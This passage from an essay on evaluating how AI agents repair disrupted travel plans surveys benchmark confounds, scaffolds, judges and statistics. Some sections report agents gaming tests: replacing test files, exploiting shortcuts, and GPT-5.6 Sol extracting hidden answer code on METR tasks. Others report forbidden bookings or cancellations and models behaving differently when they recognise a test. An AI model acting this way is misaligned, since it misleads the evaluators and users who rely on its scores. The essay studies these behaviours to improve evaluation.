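| Less able system | 45% | 10% | 50% | 35/40 = 0.875 |

The less able system repairs fewer trips but is more goal-directed. This result depends heavily on B, which nobody can observe. If the less able system could have reached 70%, its goal-directedness would be 35/60, or 0.58, and the order would reverse.

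Everitt and colleagues estimate B by breaking a task into parts and testing each part separately. Their tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated environment in which a model stacks three to five blocks of different heights:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks with an imprecise tool and build the tallest possible tower of two.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
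- Plan and execute: also build the two towers, while the environment replaces 20% of actions with random ones and adds distracting text to 20% of its updates.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

In the separate test for information gathering, the model estimates the height of one block. The researchers then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size as the model's and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The builder's average result is B.

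They tested eight models in March and April 2025, all now old. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a stable property.

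Another test resembles plan repair. The model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed when it reached a set height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the heights that the models eventually reached broadly matched their goal-directedness.

If a model also makes little effort on the separate parts, the estimate of B is too low and the model seems more goal-directed than it is. The estimate is too high when a model can do every part but doesn't see how they fit together, so its poor planning looks like lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the tasks, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also note that a model may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

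For the itinerary, an evaluator could separately test whether the system can find the remaining flights, check connections, compare costs and make a booking. The control suggested earlier, which gives the system the changed trip as a fresh problem, provides another estimate of B.

The formula helps explain a low repair score, but it doesn't distinguish agents from conventional planners. A conventional planner such as IPyHOPPER searches as far as its program and time limit allow, so it would presumably score close to 1.

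### False beliefs and internal probes

A system can also fail because it misunderstands its situation, even if it acts sensibly on that understanding. For example, it may book a flight that lands at 11:00 because it misread the arrival time as 08:00. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, move one square at a time through grids with walls until it reached a goal.

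In the behavioural tests, rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance, so the model wasn't relying on a particular layout. But it was easily distracted. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A travel test could include a similar decoy, such as a lounge voucher that has no bearing on the request.

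The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations what was in each square. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it often missed walls. Another probe was trained to predict the model's next moves. Just before the model acted, this probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, but it rarely got five in a row right.

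On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure probably overstates the case. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can easily fit a wrong map by chance. The match was 88.4% in the most open grids that produced errors but only 37.4% in mazes, where fewer moves fit. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%). When the researchers altered activations to test whether the model was using this information, its actions changed only if they altered every layer at once. The probes therefore show that the model contains information about the goal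 and the next moves, but not that this information controls its actions.

An evaluator without access to activations can instead ask the system, after it has booked, when each flight arrives. If it gives 08:00 for the flight that lands at 11:00, a false belief may have caused the failure. The system could also have made that mistake after booking, so the log should record what it read before it chose.

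### Who did the repairing

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent had to collect trade records from a faulty data service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. The scaffold did nearly all of this itself, retrying failed requests, fetching every page, removing the duplicates and submitting the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

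The researchers then had the model make these decisions instead of the scaffold, and scored the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models now scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to 0.000 (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller experiment on one task, the researchers changed the scaffold and the scoring separately. All seven models submitted identical records when the scaffold made the decisions, so better scoring alone could not distinguish them.

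Removing the scaffold's help can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the scaffold handled the routine work, but submitted nothing when it had to do everything itself. It therefore scored zero for failing to assemble and send the records, not for poor decisions about faults. In the travel test, an evaluator could let the scaffold handle form-filling and payment but switch off automatic retries and any planning module, so that the score depends on how well the model chooses a new route.

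A useful rule from Zhang and colleagues is that the model must make every decision the score is meant to measure. If it doesn't, the evaluator can either return those decisions to the model or describe the result as the performance of the whole system. That result may be enough for a travel company choosing a product, but a researcher who says that a particular model has agency needs evidence that the model itself repaired the plan.

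The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The scaffolds differed in many ways, so these results don't show which component caused the gap.

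Two scaffolds can also produce equal scores while a model succeeds on different tasks with each. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Because the totals were equal, each scaffold must have succeeded on six tasks where the other failed.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is well designed to separate the model's influence from the scaffold's, because it tested every combination of three open-weight models and three scaffolds on all 642 of its coding tasks. In each combination, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. Longer runs were therefore a sign of difficulty rather than success, which is another reason to score persistence separately from repair.

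The number of scaffolds an evaluator needs depends on whether the claim is about a complete system or its underlying model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how dependably nine benchmarks could rank agents, on a scale where 1 is fully dependable. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models, because some models did well only in certain scaffolds.

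Running more tasks does not solve this problem. Let M be the variance in scores due to lasting differences between models, S the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and k the number of scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can reach at most

M / (M + S/k)

If M and S are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.86 with six. For one of the nine benchmarks, a web-browsing test, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are very uncertain, but under the formula, extra trips cannot replace extra scaffolds.

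### Success that the scorer invents

In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed because some tasks were deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An empty reply also leaves it unchanged, so the scorer counted that as a success.

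Zhu and colleagues use the case to introduce their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the scorer should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated the first requirement, seven violated the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

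Some of these faults raised scores and others lowered them. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could replace the test files and score 100% without solving any task. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites had broken some of the checks, and one agent's score on the web-browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

A travel test with unsolvable trips is open to the same loophole as τ-bench. The scorer should therefore require the system to report that no acceptable plan remains and to identify the conflict. Before testing any real system, the evaluator should also run a few trivial programs through the test, such as one that does nothing, one that always retries and one that always declares the trip impossible. If any of them scores well on a measure of plan repair, the measure is faulty.

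An agent may also find a shortcut that the evaluator didn't foresee. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, distinguish three steps. The test exposes something that can raise the score, the agent exploits it, and the score then misleads people about the agent's ability. They measure the distortion as

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

In one case, the task was to discover an efficient sorting method, but the best method was already public. The agent submitted the published method, showed no sign of searching for one itself, and got full marks. This broke no rule, but the score wasn't evidence that the agent could have discovered the method.

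The researchers examined 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. They report exploited shortcuts in 67.0% of the records from one science benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, the source of the sorting case. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. These effects are large, but they come only from cases that allowed a comparison, so they don't estimate typical inflation. An LLM also made the initial judgements, although the researchers checked them against the records. In the travel test, an agent with web access might find the benchmark's accepted itineraries online. Rerunning the same trips with that page blocked would measure G.

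### When evaluators disagree

Even without a loophole, the result can depend on the scorer. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's scorer compared the final database and the required actions with the correct answer, while an LLM judge read the conversation and the log of tool calls. The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the scorer in only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 conversations that the scorer failed, the judge passed 929.

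To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. The percentages below are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last column covers 11 cases in which the agent broke the rules by changing the database, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes caught |
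|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scorer | 81.8% | 11 of 11 |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 0 of 11 |
| LLM judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 0 of 11 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 76.6% | 11 of 11 |

The rule in the last row uses no language model and checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. Marking every conversation as correct would have agreed with people 56.8% of the time, and the LLM judge did hardly better. A stronger judge missed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

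The human labels also have weaknesses. Both labellers worked for the same organisation, and they often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the policy (kappa 0.306 after discussing the criteria). The agents and the main judge were older models. But the log records the forbidden changes, and missing all 11 is a serious failure for a judge whose repeated verdicts are so consistent.

In the travel test, a judge of this kind might pass an agent that politely reports a successful rebooking made with a colleague's login. A rule that compares actual purchases with permitted ones would catch this, but it wouldn't show whether the agent bought the right ticket, so the evaluator also needs to check the final itinerary. Evaluators should report chance-corrected agreement for any human or LLM judge. Caban found no such figure in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents.

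### Practice on similar tasks

A system may repair trips well because it has practised on similar ones, as the small model that Hui and colleagues trained had. The resulting ability is still real, because people also learn to deal with cancelled flights by dealing with them. But it may not extend to other disruptions.

Training can also suit a model to a particular scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in its maker's scaffold than in the benchmark's own, on a subset of ten scenarios. The researchers think the model's training closely matched the scaffold's tools. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, says performance held up across several scaffolds and links this to varied tools and environments in the training data. Neither source isolates the effect of training by comparing otherwise identical models with and without it.

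Generating new trips for each test makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers. But if every trip follows the same template, with a cancelled flight and one good replacement, the model may have learned the template. A better control is to keep some types of disruption out of any published material. If a system repairs 85% of cancelled flights but only 40% of equally difficult ferry closures, which no public benchmark includes, practice on cancelled flights is a plausible reason for the gap. The evaluator would need to confirm that the two sets are equally difficult, for example by checking that a conventional planner or a group of people does equally well on both.

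### Recognising a test

Models can often recognize when they are being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Berglund and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models, when asked, distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Recognition matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed.

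*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed findings on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements of such awareness to the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely, and that this awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. Other work found that models were more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability.

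If that pattern holds for travel agents, recognition of the test could distort some results more than others. A cancelled flight looks like an ordinary task, but a colleague's saved login that happens to unlock the only remaining seat looks like a trap, and a system that suspects a trap may obey the rule only for that reason. It would then break the rule less often in the test than in real use.

Searching the system's written reasoning for words such as "test" is not enough to establish whether it recognised the evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare, but warns that they give only a lower bound on recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An evaluator can instead write two versions of the same trip, one with invented airlines and suspiciously neat prices, and one built from real timetables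 and bookings. If the system uses the forbidden login more often in the realistic version, recognising the test probably affected its behaviour. A prompt that warns of faults, like the one in ToolMaze, also reveals part of what is being tested, so the evaluator should use the same prompt for both versions.

### Chance and repeated runs

Suppose a system meets the disruption in 100 runs and recovers in 60. If the runs are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n runs is

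1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.096

The true recovery rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

If two systems have recovery rates of 60% and 50%, each from 100 independent runs, an evaluator can't rank them with confidence, because the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Giving both systems the same trips usually helps, because the evaluator can then compare them trip by trip, without differences in trip difficulty affecting the comparison.

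Repeating the same trip adds less information than trying a new one, because runs of one trip tend to turn out alike. If an evaluator runs each trip m times and the outcomes have a correlation of r, the margin of error is √(1 + (m − 1)r) times what it would be if the runs were independent. For ten trips run ten times each, with r = 0.5, it rises from about 10 points to 23. Im's 2,160 conversations were 24 runs of each of 90 tasks. Treating them as independent would give the 56.2% agreement a margin of about 2 points. Im allowed for the grouping and got an interval from 49.6% to 62.7%, which is about three times as wide.

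Evaluators still need repeated runs to find out whether a system is consistent. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50 runs each, the two had nearly the same average score, 0.930 and 0.924. But in the worst fifth of their runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.720 and Claude Haiku 0.799. A traveller who must not miss the meeting might reasonably prefer Claude Haiku.

Repeating a task can also show what recovery depends on. On one task, GPT-4o sometimes succeeded completely and sometimes scored zero, so the researchers ran the task 30 times. The model tended to start by requesting page 0 of the records, which was the wrong page number. It changed that request in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures. A single run would have suggested that the model either could or couldn't recover from its mistake, but it recovered about half the time.

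Running a test more times does not remove an error that affects every run in the same way. Caban cites a study in which switching the simulated user changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. If a simulated traveller approves each booking, the evaluator should repeat some trips with a different simulated traveller.

### Controls for each rival cause

| Rival cause | Control | Result that would reveal it |
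|---|---|---|
| Too little ability | Test each part of the task alone, and give the changed trip as a fresh problem | The system fails these too |
| Ability not used | Calculate goal-directedness | The system does the parts well but the whole repair badly |
| False belief | Ask for the arrival times and compare them with the log | The choice would have been right if the belief had been true |
| Distraction | Add an irrelevant but attractive item | The system changes its plan to get the item |
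| Scaffold does the repairing | Switch off retries and planning modules, and run a script with no model | The score collapses, or the script does as well as the model |
| Model suits one scaffold | Run every model in several scaffolds | The ranking of models changes |
| Loophole in the task | Run programs that do nothing, always retry or always give up | One of them scores well |
| Access to the answer | Block the source and rerun the same trips | The score falls |
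| Lenient judge | Compare verdicts with the log and with human labels | The judge passes forbidden purchases |
| Practice on similar tasks | Use unpublished types of disruption of equal difficulty | The system does much worse on the new types |
| Recognition of the test | Run obvious and realistic versions of the same trip | Violations rise in the realistic version |
| Chance | Use more trips, repeat each one and allow for the grouping | The difference lies within the margin of error |
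| Choice of simulated user | Repeat some trips with another simulator | The score changes although the system is the same |

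## Comparing the results with other measures of agentic capability

A repair score may only measure what an ordinary test of task success already does, even after an evaluator has ruled out help from the scaffold, loopholes and lenient judges. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the repair score with other scores for the same systems.

### Traits and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that a test score reflects both a trait, which the tester wants to measure, and a method, such as a questionnaire or an observer's rating. To separate the two, they measured several traits by several methods and set out all the correlations in a matrix.

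In this case the traits could be plan repair, trade-off explanation and ordinary success, meaning success when nothing goes wrong. The methods could be two settings, travel tasks and tool tasks like those in ToolMaze. Each model then has six scores. In this invented set of correlations, bold marks the same trait measured in both settings:

| | Travel: success | Travel: repair | Travel: explanation | Tools: success | Tools: repair |
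|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: repair | 0.85 | | | | |
| Travel: explanation | 0.60 | 0.60 | | | |
| Tools: success | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.35 | | |
| Tools: repair | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.35 | 0.85 | |
| Tools: explanation | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.50** | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The repair scores for trips and tool tasks correlate at 0.55, so they have something in common. But repair in one setting correlates almost as strongly with ordinary success in the other (0.50), and much more strongly with ordinary success in the same setting (0.85). A model's success on undisturbed trips is therefore a better predictor of how well it repairs trips than its repair score in tool tasks.

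The repair score therefore seems to reflect mostly general ability and the format of the tasks. Ordinary success in the two settings together accounts for this share of the variation in travel repair:

(0.85² + 0.50² − 2 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) ≈ 0.72

By the same regression, about 13 of the remaining 28 percentage points are common to repair in both settings and unrelated to ordinary success. They could come from a distinct ability to repair plans. If the success scores are noisy, some may be general ability that those scores didn't capture.

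Noise in the repair scores can't fully explain why they correlate only 0.55 with each other but 0.85 with ordinary success. If errors in different scores are independent, a score's correlation with any other score can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a repair score that correlates 0.85 with ordinary success must have a reliability of at least 0.72. Removing the noise from both repair scores would therefore raise their correlation to 0.76 at most (0.55/0.72).

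Explanation does somewhat better in this example. Its two scores correlate at 0.50, which is well above its correlation with the other traits across settings (0.35) but below its correlation with them within the same setting (0.60).

An evaluator can also treat scaffolds as methods. Hardy and colleagues estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on a web-browsing test to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. If the travel and tool tasks use only one scaffold, the matrix can't show how much the scores depend on it.

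### Why ten models are too few

With ten models, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of about −0.12 to 0.88. The interval for 0.85 runs from 0.47 to 0.96, so a sample this small could not show that the gap in the example is real. With 40 independent models, the interval for 0.55 would narrow to between 0.29 and 0.74, and the gap would be clear.

The formula behind these intervals assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. If ten related models provided only as much information as four independent ones, the interval for the correlation of 0.55 would run from −0.87 to 0.99. The correlations also depend on which models are included. Adding a small, old model that fails at everything would raise them all, because it would come last on every score.

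Testing in more settings also helps. Hardy and colleagues project that the reliability of model rankings across varied agent tasks would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 if the same number of tasks came from nine. An evaluator who can test 900 disruptions would therefore learn more about repair in general from 100 in each of nine fields, such as travel, warehousing and software, than from 900 in travel alone.

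### Whether repair and explanation can share a score

A single score for repair and explanation would make sense if the two were strongly correlated across settings. In the invented matrix their correlation is only 0.35, so they share about 12% of their variation. The real correlation is unknown without a benchmark that scores both.

Experiments that change one thing about a system offer another kind of evidence. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes one that switched on extended reasoning in an open-weight planning model for 40 industrial maintenance tasks. The share of outputs rated clear rose from 61% to 92%, but the agent was no better at retrieving data or choosing the right sequence of steps. The result comes from an unpublished student project, and clarity is only loosely related to explaining a trade-off, but the experiment does illustrate how a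 system can write more clearly without acting any better.

Pooling the two scores would also hide differences that matter to a buyer. A system that repairs 90% of trips and properly explains 30% of its choices has the same average as one that scores 60% on both. A traveller who approves every purchase might prefer the second system because it explains more of its choices. The first might suit a traveller who is asleep when the airline cancels the flight.

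### What other evaluations observe

Most evaluations of agents record something about repair, but few isolate it:

| Evaluation | What it records | Evidence about repair | Evidence about trade-off explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success | The final state | Only if the agent happened to meet trouble | None |
| Time horizon | Success against the time tasks take people | Part of success on long tasks, but not reported separately | None |
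| Repeated runs | How often the same task succeeds | Whether recovery is dependable | None, unless the evaluator compares explanations too |
| Long-running simulation | Many linked decisions | Repeated repairs, and drift away from the goal | None, unless the evaluator asks for explanations |
| Goal-Plan-Action framework | The agent's goal, plan and actions | Whether a new plan deals with what triggered it | The stated rationale, but not what the agent gave up |

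Repeated runs show how consistently a system repairs the same trip, which an average success rate does not. If a system succeeds in 80% of runs and attempts each trip three times, it could repair anywhere from 40% of trips every time, if its failures are spread across as many trips as possible, to 80%, if they are concentrated on the same trips.

Long simulations can reveal whether an agent drifts from its goal, which a plan-repair test that ends after one cancellation can't detect. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* cites a stock-trading simulation in which every agent tested drifted to some extent, particularly when it had competing objectives or had to switch goals.

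The Goal-Plan-Action framework in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* uses separate LLM judges for seven measures: goal fulfilment, plan quality, tool selection, plan adherence, tool calling, logical consistency and execution efficiency. Repair falls under plan quality, which includes judging replans, and logical consistency, which includes acknowledging and recovering from errors.

On 59 agent records, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general judge found at most 154. These figures do not account for false alarms. Scores for plan quality, the measure closest to repair, were initially the least consistent across repeated judgements, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement). Alpha rose to 0.81 after the researchers tuned the prompt for consistency.

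The framework also requires an explicit plan for the judge to assess. In two of the three datasets, the agents' records contained no such plan, so the researchers left out the judges of plan quality and plan adherence. To use this method for the itinerary, an evaluator should have the system record its plan before the airline cancels the flight.

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) sort agent evaluations into five dimensions, and one successful repair can involve all of them. The system notices the cancellation (environmental interaction), changes its approach (learning and adaptation) without guidance (autonomy), still gets the traveller to the meeting (goal-directed behaviour) and keeps the settled bookings (temporal coherence). A low repair score therefore doesn't show by itself which dimension is weak.

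None of the five definitions mentions explaining a choice. The closest is temporal coherence, which Lassiter and Bent define as logical consistency across memory, context and intent. A system whose explanation contradicted its earlier choices would be less coherent by this definition, but a system that never explained anything could still be coherent.

Their discussion of agent architecture gives another reason to include unpublished types of disruption. A purely reactive agent follows condition-action rules, so it can act only in situations its designers considered in advance.

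### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time t that a task takes a person. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. Success on 80% of tasks is a harder standard. If b is 1, the model reaches it only on tasks a quarter as long.

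Long tasks give an agent many chances to make mistakes and recover from them, so repair probably contributes to the time horizon. But a model that makes no mistakes can have the same horizon as one that makes many and fixes them all. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's list of ways in which its original tasks differed from real ones. The tasks could be scored automatically, involved no other agents, rarely required economical use of a limited resource and rarely had penalties for mistakes. Rebooking a trip differs from them on the last two points, since money is limited and a repeated payment buys a second ticket. The list supports the conclusion that a long horizon is weak evidence of careful repair, which is narrower than Witkin's conclusion that people can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark.

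The horizon can also depend heavily on how METR scores cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

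Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because doing so removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR (2026) regards none of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

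*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version that METR released in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from a report in The Information, so they are less certain than METR's own.

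The update also covers work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Explaining a trade-off requires both checkable figures and reasons that depend on judgement, so scores for the figures may improve faster than scores for the reasons.

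### Whether rankings predict later performance

A competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment gives some evidence on predictive validity. The organisers ranked teams on a public leaderboard and then on hidden tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between the two rankings was −0.13 on the execution track, where 13 teams had both scores, and 0.69 on the planning track, with 20 teams.

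In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (June 2026), Patel and colleagues give a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution result and call it only suggestive. This result is good evidence that the public ranking was an imperfect guide, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking was useless. The planning result is firmer, although average scores on that track fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, so many were tied.

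Patel and colleagues propose three checks. For the travel test, an evaluator could:

- hold back a random sample of trips and see whether the ranking stays the same;
- rank systems on cancelled flights and check the ranking on closed hotels;
- rename the airlines, reword the requests, shift the dates and add irrelevant details.

They consider the random sample the weakest check because passing it shows little, though failing it would be strong evidence of a problem. They would consider their concern justified only if the rank correlation fell below 0.85 on at least two of the three.

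They also want leaderboards to rank systems by predictive validity, but this is a correlation between two rankings, so it describes a whole set of systems and can't rank its members. Their formula instead takes each system's average score and subtracts penalties for an unstable rank and uneven results. They have not fixed the weights or tested the formula.

Other evidence is more favourable to rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used eight agent benchmarks to test whether results on a few tasks can predict results on a whole benchmark. With the best methods of choosing tasks, the predicted ranking put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order in the worst case. It also reports that predictions of the actual scores could fail badly even when the ranking was nearly right. The ranking result is compatible with the less favourable evidence from hidden tasks, because predicting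 the rest of a familiar benchmark is easier than predicting performance on hidden tasks. Teams of similar ability would also change places by chance more often than a varied set of agents.

Success rates can fall sharply when the tasks change. Patel and colleagues describe an equipment benchmark on which agents passed 84.1% of bearing tasks but 42.7% of motor tasks in the same format. When the researchers phrased requests vaguely, as operators might, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%.

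None of this evidence shows how agents perform in deployment. Patel and colleagues have no data linking rankings to outcomes such as how often human operators override an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer by estimating how often agents complete real research tasks at the company. The October estimate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

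These rates seem low beside a horizon of a working week. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The comparison is loose, because the tasks and scoring differ and OpenAI's figures are its own estimates. Still, if task length alone determined success, a model with a week-long horizon would complete well over half of tasks that take an afternoon. A plan-repair score from tests with tidy booking tools could likewise overstate performance with real airlines.

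### Four uses of a score

The further evidence that a repair score needs depends on what somebody wants to do with it.

A travel company choosing between systems mainly needs the ranking to hold for its own customers. It could replay disruptions from its records, run each system in the scaffold it would use in practice, and compare repairs, costs and broken rules. Rankings of complete systems tend to be more reliable than rankings of models, so this is the least demanding of the four uses.

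Deciding how closely people should supervise a system requires knowing how often it fails, but Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they analysed. Rare failures are especially hard to measure. If a system makes no forbidden purchase in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 3%, or 300 forbidden purchases in 10,000 trips. If a person has to approve each booking, the evaluator should also test whether the system's explanations help that person reject the bad ones.

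People who track the risks of autonomous systems need evidence about the specific activity that worries them. In September 2026, METR (2026) used five tasks and other evidence to assess whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company. METR did not try to determine whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or had particular alignment properties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relied on internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A travel repair score would be a minor part of such an assessment, as a sign of how the system reacts to obstacles.

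The purpose also affects how to treat cheating. For someone tracking risk, a booking made with a colleague's login is itself a finding, because it shows what the system will do when it has no permitted option left. But counting cheating as ordinary success would still be misleading, because a model that extracts the answer to a 270-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 270 hours of work.

Attributing agency in a philosophical sense requires specifying an account of agency and arguing that the tested behaviour meets it, which on some accounts takes evidence about the system's architecture. Moral claims require more, and rebooking a flight is not enough to establish them, however well the system explains its choice. On many views, a system can be held responsible for a broken promise only if it can understand and respond to moral reasons. Claiming that people owe the system something would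 require evidence that it has interests of its own.

### A report without a total

A results sheet can serve all these readers if it reports each measure separately. The sheet below describes an invented system with automatic retries switched off. Explanation scores cover the 120 trips the system repaired after an announced cancellation.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no disruption | 86% (172 of 200) | 81–90% |
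| Repair after an announced cancellation | 60% (120 of 200) | 53–67% |
| The same test with the scaffold but no model | 3% (6 of 200) | 1–6% |
| Repair after a hidden fault | 22% (44 of 200) | 17–28% |
| Trips repaired in all of three runs | 40% (20 of 50) | 28–54% |
| Unsolvable trips recognised | 70% (35 of 50) | 56–81% |
| Forbidden purchases, when one was available | 4% (4 of 100) | 2–10% |
| Explanations with every figure correct | 95% (114 of 120) | 90–98% |
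| Explanations with a priority that fits the request | 65% (78 of 120) | 56–73% |
| New choices predicted from the system's reported weights | 66% (66 of 100) | 56–75% |
| New choices predicted from an outsider's estimate | 64% (64 of 100) | 54–73% |

A travel company could see that the system handles most announced cancellations but misses or mishandles most hidden faults. If every trip were equally difficult, a system that repairs 60% of them would repair only 22% three times in a row (0.60³). The system's result for repeated runs is higher than that, so it is probably dependable on some kinds of trip.

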